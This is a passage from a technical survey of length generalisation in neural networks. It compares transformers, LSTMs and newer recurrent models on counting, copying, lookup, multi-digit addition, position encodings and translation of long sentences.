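The experimenters removed the first obstacle by beginning each string with a starting number. A 20-item string that starts at 45 trains the model on number words up to 65, even though no training string has more than 50 items. They removed the second by randomly shifting the positions during training, as Liu and colleagues did for parity.

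They also tested modular counting, where the count returns to 0 after 9, and selective counting, where the output at each token is the number of times its symbol has appeared. The comparison included the linear recurrent models S4, Mamba and RWKV. Their state updates are linear in the state, so training can process a whole sequence in parallel. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four-layer networks at lengths beyond the training range, using the best of five seeds.

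| Task | Transformer, rotary code | Transformer, sine code | LSTM | S4 | Mamba | RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count from a given start | 98.9 | 48.6 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Count modulo 10 | 11.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 16.6 | 12.8 |
| Selective count | 52.5 | 100 | 100 | 72.9 | 97.0 | 100 |
| Selective count modulo 4 | 39.8 | 98.2 | 100 | 37.8 | 59.7 | 56.8 |

The LSTM was perfect on all four tasks, even with one layer and even when Chang and Bisk used the median seed instead of the best. No single position code worked for the transformer on all four. Best-seed results also overstate how well some models typically do. For example, Mamba's median on counting from a given start was 51.7%.

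The rotary code's one success was 98.9% accuracy at test length 100. Accuracy fell to 22.1% at test length 200, with the training length still 50. Chang and Bisk know of no general way for a transformer to solve this task, and they conclude that unfamiliar counts are a separate obstacle from unfamiliar positions.

They attribute the LSTM's success to the fact that it reads an item and adds one to the count in the same step. A transformer cannot count step by step like this, so it has to find a parallel method. For modular counting, it can subtract the first token's position from the current token's position and take the remainder. Rotary position encoding does not allow this when all the tokens are identical, because it changes only the attention weights, and the average of identical values is the same whatever the weights. With this encoding, the transformer failed even on its training lengths.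 Selective counting needs attention that ignores position, which rotary encoding makes difficult.

Chang and Bisk suspect that the newer recurrent models count less well because their state updates lack the nonlinear function of older networks. Their results only partly support this, since S4's update is also linear but it was perfect on the first two tasks. S4 applies the same update at every token, which suits a row of identical items but not a task where the update should depend on the symbol.

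A more recent comparison suggests that the gates are responsible instead. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, trained newer recurrent models on sequences of length 128 and tested them at lengths up to 2,048. On $a^nb^n$, Mamba-2 fell from 100% to 24%. A version of xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, still scored 89%, although its state update is linear like Mamba-2's.

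Hartl and colleagues attribute the gap to how each model writes to memory. In Mamba-2, a single learned signal controls both writing and forgetting, much as in a GRU, while xLSTM has separate gates and can add to memory without erasing. A third model, Gated DeltaNet, replaces the value stored under the same key, so a repeated symbol can overwrite the earlier count instead of adding to it. On a majority-counting task at length 2,048, Gated DeltaNet scored 27% and xLSTM scored 76%.

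The researchers develop xLSTM themselves. Their tests included neither an ordinary LSTM nor a transformer. The version that counted well failed on parity and the other state-tracking tasks. With added layers whose gates depend on the previous hidden state, as in the original LSTM, it solved those tasks perfectly at every tested length but counted less accurately on the hardest long sequences.

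## Copying and looking up earlier text

Transformers usually extrapolate further than LSTMs on tasks like repeating a string. These tasks require access to every token in the string, whereas counting requires keeping only a single number.

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained networks to copy random strings of up to 50 letters. Each input was a string followed by a copy marker, after which the network had to reproduce the string. They trained every network until it copied strings in this range perfectly, then tested it on strings of up to 1,000 letters. The accuracy of the LSTM and Mamba fell to zero almost as soon as the strings passed 50 letters, while that of the transformers declined gradually. Transformers with ALiBi or no position code stayed much more accurate than one with the rotary code, RoPE. A transformer with a new position code, Hard-ALiBi,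 was almost perfect at 1,000 letters, although no training context had exceeded 420 tokens.

The LSTM had about 40 million parameters, compared with 160 million for the other models, because larger LSTMs were too hard to train. It also needed 20 times as many training epochs. When the training strings had up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM never learned the task.

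The scores are exact-match accuracy, so a network can score zero even if it copies part of each string correctly. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) trained the recurrent model Mamba-2 on strings of 50 to 100 tokens and scored each character separately. At length 300, the model still got 27% of the characters right.

### The memory limit

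Once a recurrent network has read the marker, its copy depends only on its state. If the state holds $m$ bits, it can take at most $2^m$ values, so the network can produce at most $2^m$ different copies. There are $D^L$ strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ letters. If all are equally likely, then

$$
\text{share copied correctly} \le \frac{2^m}{D^L} = 2^{\,m - L\log_2 D}
$$

A random letter from an alphabet of 26 carries $\log_2 26$, or about 4.7 bits, so 300 letters carry about 1,410 bits. A model with a 1,400-bit state could reproduce fewer than one in 1,000 such strings, and each bit removed from the state halves that share. No training method can remove this limit. Ordinary text is more predictable than random letters, so the same state can hold more of it.

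The limit does not explain why the LSTM failed just past 50 letters. Fifty letters carry only 235 bits, and the LSTM's four layers of 1,024 memory cells, at 32 bits per cell, could in principle hold nearly 28,000 letters.

Trained networks store much less than that. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained small linear recurrent models to copy random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. The models correctly copied about one token for every 30 numbers in their state. Each token carries 12 bits, so this is 0.4 bits per number. Even at that rate, 4,096 cells would hold about 350 letters. The rate for an LSTM may differ, but its early failure probably comes from what it learned rather than a lack of memory. Jelassi and colleagues caution that a recurrent model may have enough memory for its input without learning to use it.

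Part of the problem is that longer inputs produce states that never occurred in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu addressed this by starting training sequences from the final state of another sequence instead of from zero. This raised Mamba-2's character accuracy at length 300 from 27% to 47%, with the same architecture and training lengths.

### Matching the last few tokens

A transformer can copy without tracking its position in the string. Suppose it is copying *saltpan* and has written *saltpa*. The last letter it wrote, *a*, occurs twice in the original, followed once by *l* and once by *n*. The last two letters, *pa*, occur together only once, so the next letter must be *n*.

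Jelassi and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for this method:

1. In the first layer, each token's vector collects the few tokens just before it.
2. In the second layer, attention finds the place in the original where those tokens match the last few tokens written, and copies the token that followed.

Induction heads find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came next. They match by content, so the same weights can work at any length. Hard-ALiBi suits this method well because it adds no new position values as the string grows. Some heads can attend only to the latest one, two or more tokens, which gives the local order, while the others attend to the whole input without position information.

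Copying by matching runs of $n$ tokens fails when the same run occurs twice with different continuations, because the match cannot determine which continuation to copy. In a random string of $L$ tokens drawn from an alphabet of size $D$, the expected number of repeated pairs is about $L^2/2D^n$. For 1,000 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, that is 1.1 with runs of four and 0.04 with runs of five. Perfect five-letter matching would copy about 96% of these strings, while four-letter matching would copy only about a third. At around 4,000 letters, five-letter matching would also fail on half of the strings.

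Jelassi and colleagues tested whether the trained transformer used this method by planting repeated runs of tokens in the test strings. Repeats of up to four tokens made little difference, but accuracy fell once they reached five. The transformer's accuracy at different string lengths also closely followed that of a perfect five-token matcher.

### Why other transformers failed to copy

Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer that could duplicate long strings only when it received its own output one token at a time. Without that output, it had no recently written tokens to match.

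Repeats are also more likely when the alphabet is small. With only two symbols, a 50-token string contains 46 runs of five tokens, but only 32 different runs exist, so some must repeat. In a random 500-token string of these symbols, a network would have to match about 21 tokens to keep the chance of a repeat below 10%.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of transformer to copy strings whose tokens were all different and strings made of only two symbols. When all the tokens were different, matching one token was enough to find what to copy next, and transformers trained up to length 40 copied strings of 50 perfectly. With two symbols, they failed to extrapolate. Untrained positions cannot explain the failure, because the experimenters had shifted the training examples along the context so that all the position vectors were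 trained.

The network could instead find its place by distance. To write the next token of a copy, it must look back $L$ tokens, where $L$ is the length of the string. Training on strings of up to 40 tokens never requires it to look back more than 40, so copying longer strings this way also requires something the network was not trained to do.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, found the same contrast after training on lengths up to 50 and testing on 101 to 150. They also proved that copying arbitrary strings is outside the class of tasks for which their theory guarantees extrapolation. For any task in that class, the first half of an input can affect the computations in the second half only through a summary whose size grows with the logarithm of the length. Copying an arbitrary string requires a summary that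 grows in proportion to its length. The theory assumes an idealised form of training, covers only learned position vectors or no position code, and does not prove that transformers must fail to extrapolate on every task outside the class.

| Experiment | Symbols | Output fed back | Score | Result on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delétang and colleagues, main test | 2 | No | Token accuracy | Near chance |
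| Delétang and colleagues, further test | 2 | Yes | Token accuracy | Perfect in the best run |
| Zhou, Bradley and colleagues | All different | Yes | Exact match | Perfect at 50 after training to 40 |
| Zhou, Bradley and colleagues | 2 | Yes | Exact match | Failed |
| Jelassi and colleagues, Hard-ALiBi | 26 | Yes | Exact match | Almost perfect at 1,000 after training to 50 |

The transformer that succeeded was scored more strictly, so the scoring does not explain the difference between the first and last rows. The network in the second row extrapolated even with two symbols. It may have matched tokens by distance, which works however often the symbols repeat.

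### When the question comes after the text

A recurrent network can need as much memory to look up one item in a string as to copy the whole string. Jelassi and colleagues gave networks a string followed by a short run of tokens from it, and asked for the tokens that came next in the string. They trained on strings of up to 30 tokens and tested on strings of up to 100. The transformers lost little accuracy, while the LSTM and Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training.

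The ranking reversed when the short run came before the string. The recurrent networks then extrapolated perfectly, matching the Hard-ALiBi transformer and beating those with ALiBi or no position encoding. When the run comes first, a network only has to store it and detect a match, much as in the flip-flop task, but when the run comes last, the network has to store everything in the string that the run might have to match.

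Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved this in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*. Suppose a recurrent network reads $n$ tokens, then receives a number $i$ and must output token number $i$. Its state formed before it received $i$, so the same state must lead to the right answer for every possible $i$. The state must therefore contain all $n$ tokens, and its size must grow in proportion to $n$. A scratchpad of any length does not help, because the network can only write down what its state still holds. The same limit applies to finding the token that followed a given one. A transformer with a fixed number of parameters can do both tasks if its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of $n$.

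The proof concerns sufficiently long texts and does not predict the length at which a particular model will fail. Wen and colleagues also tested pretrained models with about 1.3 billion parameters on questions that required information from two paragraphs. They kept 350 questions that every model answered correctly when given only those two paragraphs, then added up to six irrelevant ones. With the paragraphs in random order, the Mamba model's accuracy fell more than the transformer's. When the two useful paragraphs always came last, just before the question, every model's accuracy stayed stable. The extra length alone therefore did not cause the drop, which occurred when the useful text could be further back, with other text in between.

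Jelassi and colleagues found a similar gap between two families of pretrained language models, the Pythia transformers and Mamba. Both had trained on the same text, and Mamba was slightly better at predicting it. The models received a list of names and phone numbers and had to give the number for one name. When the list had 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion).

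The smallest transformer also beat the largest Mamba at copying ordinary text. When the experimenters shuffled the words, which made the text harder to compress, the largest Mamba could not copy any 300-token passage without error. Mamba had trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, so this was a failure of recall rather than extrapolation.

### Larger states and better training

Recurrent models can look up earlier text much better when they have more memory and training that makes them use it. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that the number of key–value pairs a linear recurrent model could recall grew roughly in proportion to the size of its state. At a fixed state size, the number of parameters made little difference. A single layer with a state as large as that of a 340-million-parameter language model learned to retrieve 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a 16,000-token context.

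Ordinary language training left much of this capacity unused. After such training, a transformer correctly predicted 95.4% of tokens when repeating a 2,048-token passage, while DeltaNet, a linear recurrent model, correctly predicted 56%. Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained both models to copy passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens and tested them on longer ones.

| Passage length | Transformer with rotary code | DeltaNet |
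|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 8,192 | 3% | Between 62% and 99.8% |
| 16,384 | Not reported | 62% |

This result is the opposite of the one on short random strings, but the conditions differed. The transformer used the rotary code, which was also the weakest in the earlier copying test. DeltaNet had a large state and was trained on passages thousands of tokens long. The test also supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step, so one mistake could not cause errors later in the copy. DeltaNet's 62% is still evidence of recall, because it predicted only about 22% of tokens correctly without having seen the passage, but it would score essentially zero under exact match at 16,384 tokens.

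Changes to training can also help with lookup. Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that were easier to predict with distant context. For one recurrent model, this raised accuracy at finding planted items from 37.2% to 54.4%, averaged over texts of about 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. The model's training contexts had 4,096 tokens, and its state size did not change. The changes to training also made prediction of ordinary text slightly worse.

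The gains can extend much further when there is little to remember. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained Mamba-2 to find a five-digit number in texts of 2,048 tokens, starting from random states that resembled those at the end of training sequences. A model with 780 million parameters found the number every time in texts of about 256,000 tokens. Five random digits carry only about 17 bits, so the task tests whether the state can keep a small item for a long time, not whether it can hold a long text.

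Models can also fail at lengths within their training range because of how they were trained. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which very small recurrent networks had to retrieve one of four pairs after a stretch of distractors. The models performed at chance even at the shortest length tested, which was within that range. Varying the distance between the pairs and the question during training raised one model's accuracy from 2.1% to 100% with the same architecture. This worked in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 without the varied distances.

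Another approach is to let a recurrent model's memory grow with the text instead of staying a fixed size. The recurrent design in *Safin-1* (2026) adds retrievable states as the input gets longer. After training on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, it outperformed other recurrent models at finding items planted in the text, with some of the largest gains at 32,000 tokens. Adding attention layers to a recurrent model also makes its memory grow with the text.

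Reading the input twice helps because the state already contains the question on the second reading, so the network can look for the answer as it goes. Boesch and Wee cite *Just Read Twice* (2024), in which recurrent language models closed most of their recall gap when the question came before the text. Their own small models did not measurably benefit from a second stream that read the input backwards and so reached the question first. Reading twice cannot remove the memory limit on copying a random string, because the state must still hold the whole string when the network starts to write.

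## Addition: position codes and number formats

A transformer can copy a string without a position code because it can use the last few tokens it wrote to find its place. To add two numbers, it has to match digits by position, because the digits that belong together, such as the two tens digits, are usually different. This makes addition a good test of how far unfamiliar positions explain transformers' failures on long inputs.

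The arithmetic doesn't change as numbers get longer. Each column combines two digits with a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 cases, all of which occur in short sums. But small transformers trained on sums of up to seven digits fail at eight, according to a summary of earlier work in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*. Others trained on one-digit and three-digit sums fail at two digits. Every position in a two-digit sum also occurs in a three-digit one, so new positions alone cannot explain that failure.

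### What is new at an unseen length

A learned absolute code adds a separate trained vector to the token at each position. After training on 40 tokens, the vector for position 41 still has its random starting values. The sinusoidal code replaces the learned vectors with a formula:

$$
p_{t,2i} = \sin\!\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2i/d}}\right), \qquad p_{t,2i+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2i/d}}\right)
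$$

Here $t$ is the position, $d$ is the length of the vector and $i$ indexes the pairs of entries. Each pair rotates like a clock hand as the position increases. The fastest hand completes a turn about every six tokens, while the slowest takes tens of thousands. Over forty tokens the slow hands cover only a small part of the circle, so by position 500 many of them point in directions they did not reach in the first forty.

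Relative position codes use the distance between two tokens. The code in T5, a family of Google language models, adds a learned number to each attention score. The number depends on the distance, and all distances beyond a threshold share the same number. A longer input therefore uses no untrained numbers, but the code cannot distinguish between distances beyond the threshold.

The rotary code turns the query and key vectors through angles proportional to their positions, which makes their product depend on distance. Each pair of entries contributes a term of the form

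$$
A\cos\bigl(\theta\,(i-j)+\varphi\bigr)
$$

where $\theta$ is the pair's fixed turning speed, and $A$ and $\varphi$ depend on the content of the two tokens. With $\theta = 0.01$ and $\varphi = 0$, the cosine is 0.92 at a distance of 40 and −1 at a distance of 314. A pair that raised the score of the right token throughout training can therefore lower it on a longer input.

A transformer with the rotary code can extrapolate when the token it must retrieve is always the same distance back. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), two-layer transformers were trained on strings of up to 16 tokens to output the token three places back. At length 48, accuracy was 100% with the rotary code but 37% with a learned absolute code, because the network with the absolute code was right at the trained positions and at chance beyond them.

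ALiBi subtracts $r(i-j)$ from the attention score between a query at position $i$ and an earlier token at position $j$. With $r = 0.1$, the penalty is 4 points at a distance of 40 and 50 points at a distance of 500, so a distant token gets almost no weight.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) gives a construction in which a causal transformer without a position code recovers exact positions. One head attends equally to all $t$ tokens so far. The start token has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0, so the average is $1/t$. A small network then converts $1/t$ into $t$, and later layers can subtract one position from another to get a distance. On longer inputs, the values of $1/t$ at neighboring positions get closer together. They differ by 0.0006 between positions 40 and 41, but by only 0.000004 between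 positions 500 and 501.

### Early comparisons of the codes

Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained transformers with 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including addition, sorting and copying. The training problems had lengths up to 20 and the test problems up to 40, with three random seeds for each position code. Nearly all the networks fitted the training range. On longer problems, transformers without a position code ranked best overall, closely followed by those with T5's code. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and the sinusoidal and rotary codes did poorly. A scratchpad helped only with addition.

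Even the top-ranked method did not solve the tasks. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the best addition result in that study reached only 1.125 times the training length.

The rotary position code also failed in a larger test. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on computer code, using contexts of 1,024 tokens. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. On one group of files, extending the context from 1,024 to 1,400 tokens raised the rotary model's perplexity from 2.1 to 252. The other two models, one with ALiBi and one with no position code, stayed between 2.1 and 2.4.

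In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) tested the role of unfamiliar positions more directly by re-running the suite of fifteen tasks with random position numbers. For each batch of training strings, they drew numbers from 1 to 2,048, one for each token in a string, and sorted them. A four-token string might get positions 17, 402, 950 and 1,733. They did the same for the test strings of 41 to 500 tokens, so the position numbers were no longer new to the model.

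The table compares the best ordinary position code for each task with the best randomised one. Scores are the best run's token accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Find the missing symbol in a repeated string | 56.5 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 62.3 | 95.1 |
| Sort digits | 91.9 | 100 |
| Duplicate a string | 52.8 | 75.1 |
| Cycle navigation | 61.9 | 73.6 |
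| Binary addition | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Simple modular arithmetic | 24.2 | 28.1 |
| Parity | 51.9 | 52.6 |

Four of the fifteen tasks were now solved by the earlier standard of 90%, up from two. Unfamiliar positions were clearly a major obstacle to reversing a string and finding a missing symbol, but not the main obstacle to parity or modular arithmetic. Binary addition improved but was still far from solved. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their method addresses only one cause of failure and mention attention dilution as another.

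Even with random positions, long strings look different from short ones. Neighbouring tokens are about 50 positions apart on average in a 40-token string, but only about 4 apart in a 500-token string. Short gaps do occur in training, but a long run of them is extremely unlikely. The designer must also choose a range that covers the longest test string. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) replaces the whole numbers with random continuous values and also reports better length generalisation.

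### Lining up the digits

In 653 + 49, the units add up to 12, so the answer ends in 2 and a 1 carries over. The tens then add up to 10, which gives a 0 and another carry, and the hundreds add up to 7, making the answer 702. A language model that writes from left to right has to produce the 7 first, although that digit depends on every column. Changing 49 to 46 makes the answer 699, so the last digit of the input can affect the first digit of the output.

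Reversing the digits of 653 + 49 = 702 gives 3 5 6 + 9 4 = 2 0 7. Each answer digit now depends only on its own column and the carry from the column before. The network can work out that carry from the previous column. For example, 3 + 9 with an answer digit of 2 must have exceeded 10, so the carry is 1.

The network still has to find the right column. The table lists three ways it might do so. Positions include the plus and equals signs.

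| Column | Digits in 653, 49 and 702 | Positions, digits reversed | Index hint | Shared position number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3, 9, 2 | 1, 5, 8 | a | 1 |
| Tens | 5, 4, 0 | 2, 6, 9 | b | 2 |
| Hundreds | 6, none, 7 | 3, none, 10 | c | 3 |

With ordinary positions, the distance back to the two digits being added depends on the length of the numbers. When both numbers have $n$ digits, one digit is $n$ tokens back and the other is $2n+1$ tokens back. These distances are 40 and 81 for 40-digit numbers, but 100 and 201 for 100-digit numbers. Reversing the digits simplifies the arithmetic, but the distances still change with the length of the numbers.

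Zhou and colleagues found that transformers trained on sums of up to 10 digits often misaligned the digits in 11-digit sums, adding neighbours of the correct digits. Writing the two digits of each column side by side did not help, because the errors moved to neighbouring positions in the answer.

Index hints label each digit with its column. The example becomes a3 b5 c6 + a9 b4 c0 = a2 b0 c7, with a 0 in the empty place. After writing b, the network can find the two earlier b's by their content and read the digits that follow, much as it does when copying. Longer sums need more labels, so Zhou and colleagues used 102 labels and gave each training sum a random run of consecutive ones. Training therefore covered every label needed for 100 digits.

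The position code can give all the digits in a column the same number, so the network can match them by position however long the sum is.

### From 40 digits to 100

Zhou and colleagues combined reversed digits, index hints and random positions with a relative code called FIRE. This code adds the following term to the attention score:

$$
b(i,j) = f\!\left(\frac{\psi(i-j)}{\psi(\max\{L,\,i\})}\right), \qquad \psi(x) = \log(cx+1)
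$$

The function $f$ is a small learned network, and $c$ and $L$ are learned numbers. The fraction compares a token's distance with the length of the text so far, so it stays between 0 and 1 on inputs of any length.

The transformers were trained on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right, while transformers with the other codes became noticeably less accurate beyond 60 digits. This contradicts the earlier finding that no code works best, at least for long additions in this format.

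The parts of the recipe depend on one another. Without index hints, every position code failed on longer sums, and transformers with FIRE or no position code did poorly even on 40-digit sums. Random positions greatly improved FIRE but made another relative code, KerpleLog, much worse.

The reach also grew faster than the training range. Networks trained on up to 10 digits did not extrapolate, but those trained on up to 20 digits reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. A ratio such as "2.5 times the training length" may therefore not hold for other training ranges.

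The wide spread among the ten runs suggests that success depends heavily on chance. Zhou and colleagues also tested every combination of three sets of starting weights and five orderings of the training data. The ordering alone could change the result greatly, but some starting weights did well with almost any ordering. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single run. Larger networks were no more reliable, and one with 5 million parameters outperformed one with 268 million on 100-digit sums.

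### Building in place value

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, extended addition from 5 digits to 50 without reversing the numbers. They padded every number on the left to the same fixed length, so matching digits were always the same distance apart. A model with relative position codes could therefore learn one distance that worked for every sum. Models with absolute codes did much worse, even when the training data included numbers shifted to other positions.

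The test sums had many more digits but the same number of tokens, because padding kept the inputs the same length in training and testing. The experimenters also used a small set of longer sums to choose which version of each network to keep. The result shows that a transformer can extend addition to longer sums once the alignment problem is removed, but not that it can learn the alignment from short sums.

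*Position Coupling* (2024) gives similar evidence for transformers with shared position numbers, which were almost perfect at 200 digits after training on sums of up to 30 digits. The paper also contains a proof that one layer with two attention heads can add numbers whose length is exponential in the size of the token vectors. Addition therefore needs very little depth when the position code shows which digits belong to the same column.

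Carries are a separate difficulty, and tests on random numbers provide little evidence about them. A carry passes through a column only when the two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A random 100-digit sum has only about a 4% chance of containing a carry that passes through three or more columns in a row. Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that five-digit training sums already include some carries that long. Adding more such examples improved accuracy on longer sums. Zhou and colleagues found that errors were about as common with a carry as without one, but their random test sums rarely contained long chains of carries.

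Structured tests can reveal failures even in networks that add very long numbers. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) describes earlier work on the Neural GPU, a recurrent design that learned binary addition from examples. Networks trained from a few random seeds could add 2,000-digit numbers, but all the trained networks failed on some highly regular sums with only a few digits.

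### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent transformers still extrapolate to longer addition problems mainly when they get extra help. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained only on reversed addition did not extrapolate. They did when the training data also included longer examples of related tasks, such as adding each column without carrying. They often extrapolated up to the length of the related examples, so part of the training data had already covered those lengths.

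Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tried six published methods for extending addition to longer numbers, including place-value codes. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some considerably, but accuracy collapsed beyond that range. According to *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), ordinary transformers still struggle to extend binary addition to longer numbers without explicit index hints.

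In the broadest recent test, no position code worked for every task. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, combined nine position codes with three network sizes and trained each combination with five seeds. Training problems went up to size 32 and test problems up to 256. None of the 27 combinations solved binary addition over the whole range. The sinusoidal code worked for looking up an item by its index, and relative codes worked for finding what followed an earlier match. On brackets of one type with unlimited nesting, only a network without a position code succeeded, and only with one seed. In a separate experiment, transformers learned binary addition only for small inputs, even when training and test lengths were the same. More data helped, and results varied widely between seeds, so part of the difficulty is learning the task at all.

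The longest extrapolation came from non-transformer models trained on detailed steps. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) gave networks a tool with pointers that could move left or right along the text and read one token at a time. The training data showed every step of sums of up to 5 digits. An LSTM and Mamba then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly, while transformers trained the same way failed to extrapolate. The long series of steps also took the transformers far beyond the positions they had seen in training, so this comparison does not isolate the cause of their failure.

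In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), small non-transformer controllers learned from step-by-step records of sums of up to 3 digits. In several runs, the controllers then correctly added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. Success depended on the training schedule, and further training did not always help.

The LSTM's success with pointers also helps explain why it fails without them. An LSTM has no position code, yet it also failed at binary addition in the fifteen-task suite, so new position values cannot be the only obstacle to longer sums. If the two digits of each column arrived together, starting with the units, an LSTM that wrote the answer as it read would have to store only the carry. When one number follows the other, it must store the whole first number, so it faces the same memory limit as in copying. Malach and colleagues proved that a scratchpad does not remove this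 limit for long sums. Pointers let the LSTM fetch each digit when it needs it, and index hints and place-value codes help a transformer find the right column, so in each case the designer has supplied part of the method for adding long numbers.

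## Translation, instructions and long documents

Early neural translation systems had the same memory limit that stops an LSTM from adding two long numbers. One recurrent network, the encoder, compressed the source sentence into a single vector, and another, the decoder, wrote the translation from that vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio removed this bottleneck with attention, which let the decoder draw on a separate vector for each source word. The transformer later used attention without recurrence.

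Most LSTMs that researchers have compared with transformers on translation also use attention, so their memory of the source sentence grows with its length. These comparisons are therefore mainly evidence about how each network handles position and length, not about the limits of a fixed-size memory.

### Sentences longer than those in training

Translation systems with attention still did poorly on long sentences. *Modeling Source Syntax for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports that recurrent systems did surprisingly badly on sentences of more than 50 words. It suggests that this was because the training data contained no sentences that long and the systems tended to stop too early. *Information-Propogation-Enhanced Neural Machine Translation by Relation Model* (2017) includes an early comparison of a recurrent system with a transformer. Both got worse beyond 50 words, but the transformer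 declined more sharply and fell behind the recurrent system.

In *On the Relation between Position Information and Sentence Length*, Neishi and Yoshinaga (2019) removed every training pair with more than 49 subwords (words or pieces of words) in either language. They then compared an LSTM with attention and four transformers of about the same size on translation from English into Japanese and German. They measured performance with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a reference translation.

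Over the whole test set, the standard transformer scored higher than the LSTM, with 38.4 to 36.7 in Japanese and 21.0 to 20.0 in German. But its score dropped more than any other model's on sentences of 50 to 59 subwords, and it came last on sentences of 60 or more. In German, the other four models translated these long sentences about as well as shorter ones.

The standard transformer used the sinusoidal position code. A second transformer used relative distances instead, a third used a small recurrent network (a GRU) that read the words in order, and a fourth used both relative distances and the GRU. All three alternatives beat the standard transformer overall and on the longest sentences, so most of the standard transformer's extra loss on long sentences came from its position code rather than from attention itself.

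Part of the problem was that the standard transformer stopped too early. When the source sentence had 50 to 59 subwords, most of its translations ended at around 50 subwords or fewer. Neishi and Yoshinaga found a similar error on short sentences, so new position values don't fully explain the problem. After training only on sentences of 34 to 49 subwords, the standard transformer made its translations of much shorter sentences too long, although it had seen every position in training. The transformer with only the GRU, which had no explicit position code, did the same. The two transformers with relative distances avoided this error.

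### Longer instructions

In *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues found that the transformer did better on a different kind of task, in which each input is an instruction that applies a series of functions to strings of symbols and the network must write the result. For example, "echo remove_first D K , E F" gives E F F, because "remove_first" discards D K and "echo" repeats the last symbol.

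The models were trained on instructions with up to 8 functions and tested on instructions with 9 to 35. The transformer got 50% of the longer instructions exactly right, and an LSTM with attention got 30%. When the training data included instructions of all lengths, the transformer scored 92% on an ordinary test set and the LSTM scored 79%.

A difference in extrapolation explains only part of the 20-point gap. Hupkes and colleagues also trained versions of the networks on all lengths and compared scores on instructions with the same number of functions. The transformer did worse at every number of functions when its training data lacked long instructions. The LSTM's scores were very similar either way, so it had trouble with long instructions even when it had trained on some.

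The task also favours the transformer because many of the functions copy or rearrange strings. Reversing a string was hard for the LSTM but no harder for the transformer than several simpler functions. The researchers did not tune either network for the task, and they warn against drawing general conclusions about the architectures from these scores.

Ending the output too soon was a minor cause of errors here. Only 22% of the LSTM's wrong answers and 8% of the transformer's were contained in the correct answer, as a truncated answer would be. The number of steps mattered more. *Iterative Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2021) reports over 90% accuracy on the same test for a transformer that used relative positions and wrote out intermediate results, much as models do with a scratchpad.

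### Learning when to stop

A network that writes its output one token at a time usually stops by producing a special end token. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) found in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* that learning to predict this token can harm extrapolation, even when the experimenters choose where the output ends during testing.

The harm arises because the end token's probability depends on length. If every training string has 88 to 116 tokens, an end token at position 50 is wrong whatever the string contains. A network can therefore reduce its error by tracking its position. On a longer string, this record takes values that never occurred in training and can disturb the rest of the hidden state.

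Newman and colleagues first tested LSTMs on strings with two types of bracket and limited nesting. They trained some with end tokens and some without, then tested them on strings about ten times as long as those in training. The score measured how reliably the LSTM favoured the right type of closing bracket. With brackets nested up to six deep, the median score was 0.68 with end tokens and 0.98 without. Both kinds of LSTM scored perfectly within the training range.

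The hidden states formed clusters that corresponded to the brackets still open. In the LSTMs trained with end tokens, each cluster was stretched out, and the state moved from one end to the other as the string went on. On longer strings, the states gathered at the tips of the clusters or left them. The experiment may overstate the effect, because the training strings were all fairly long, which made tracking length unusually useful during training.

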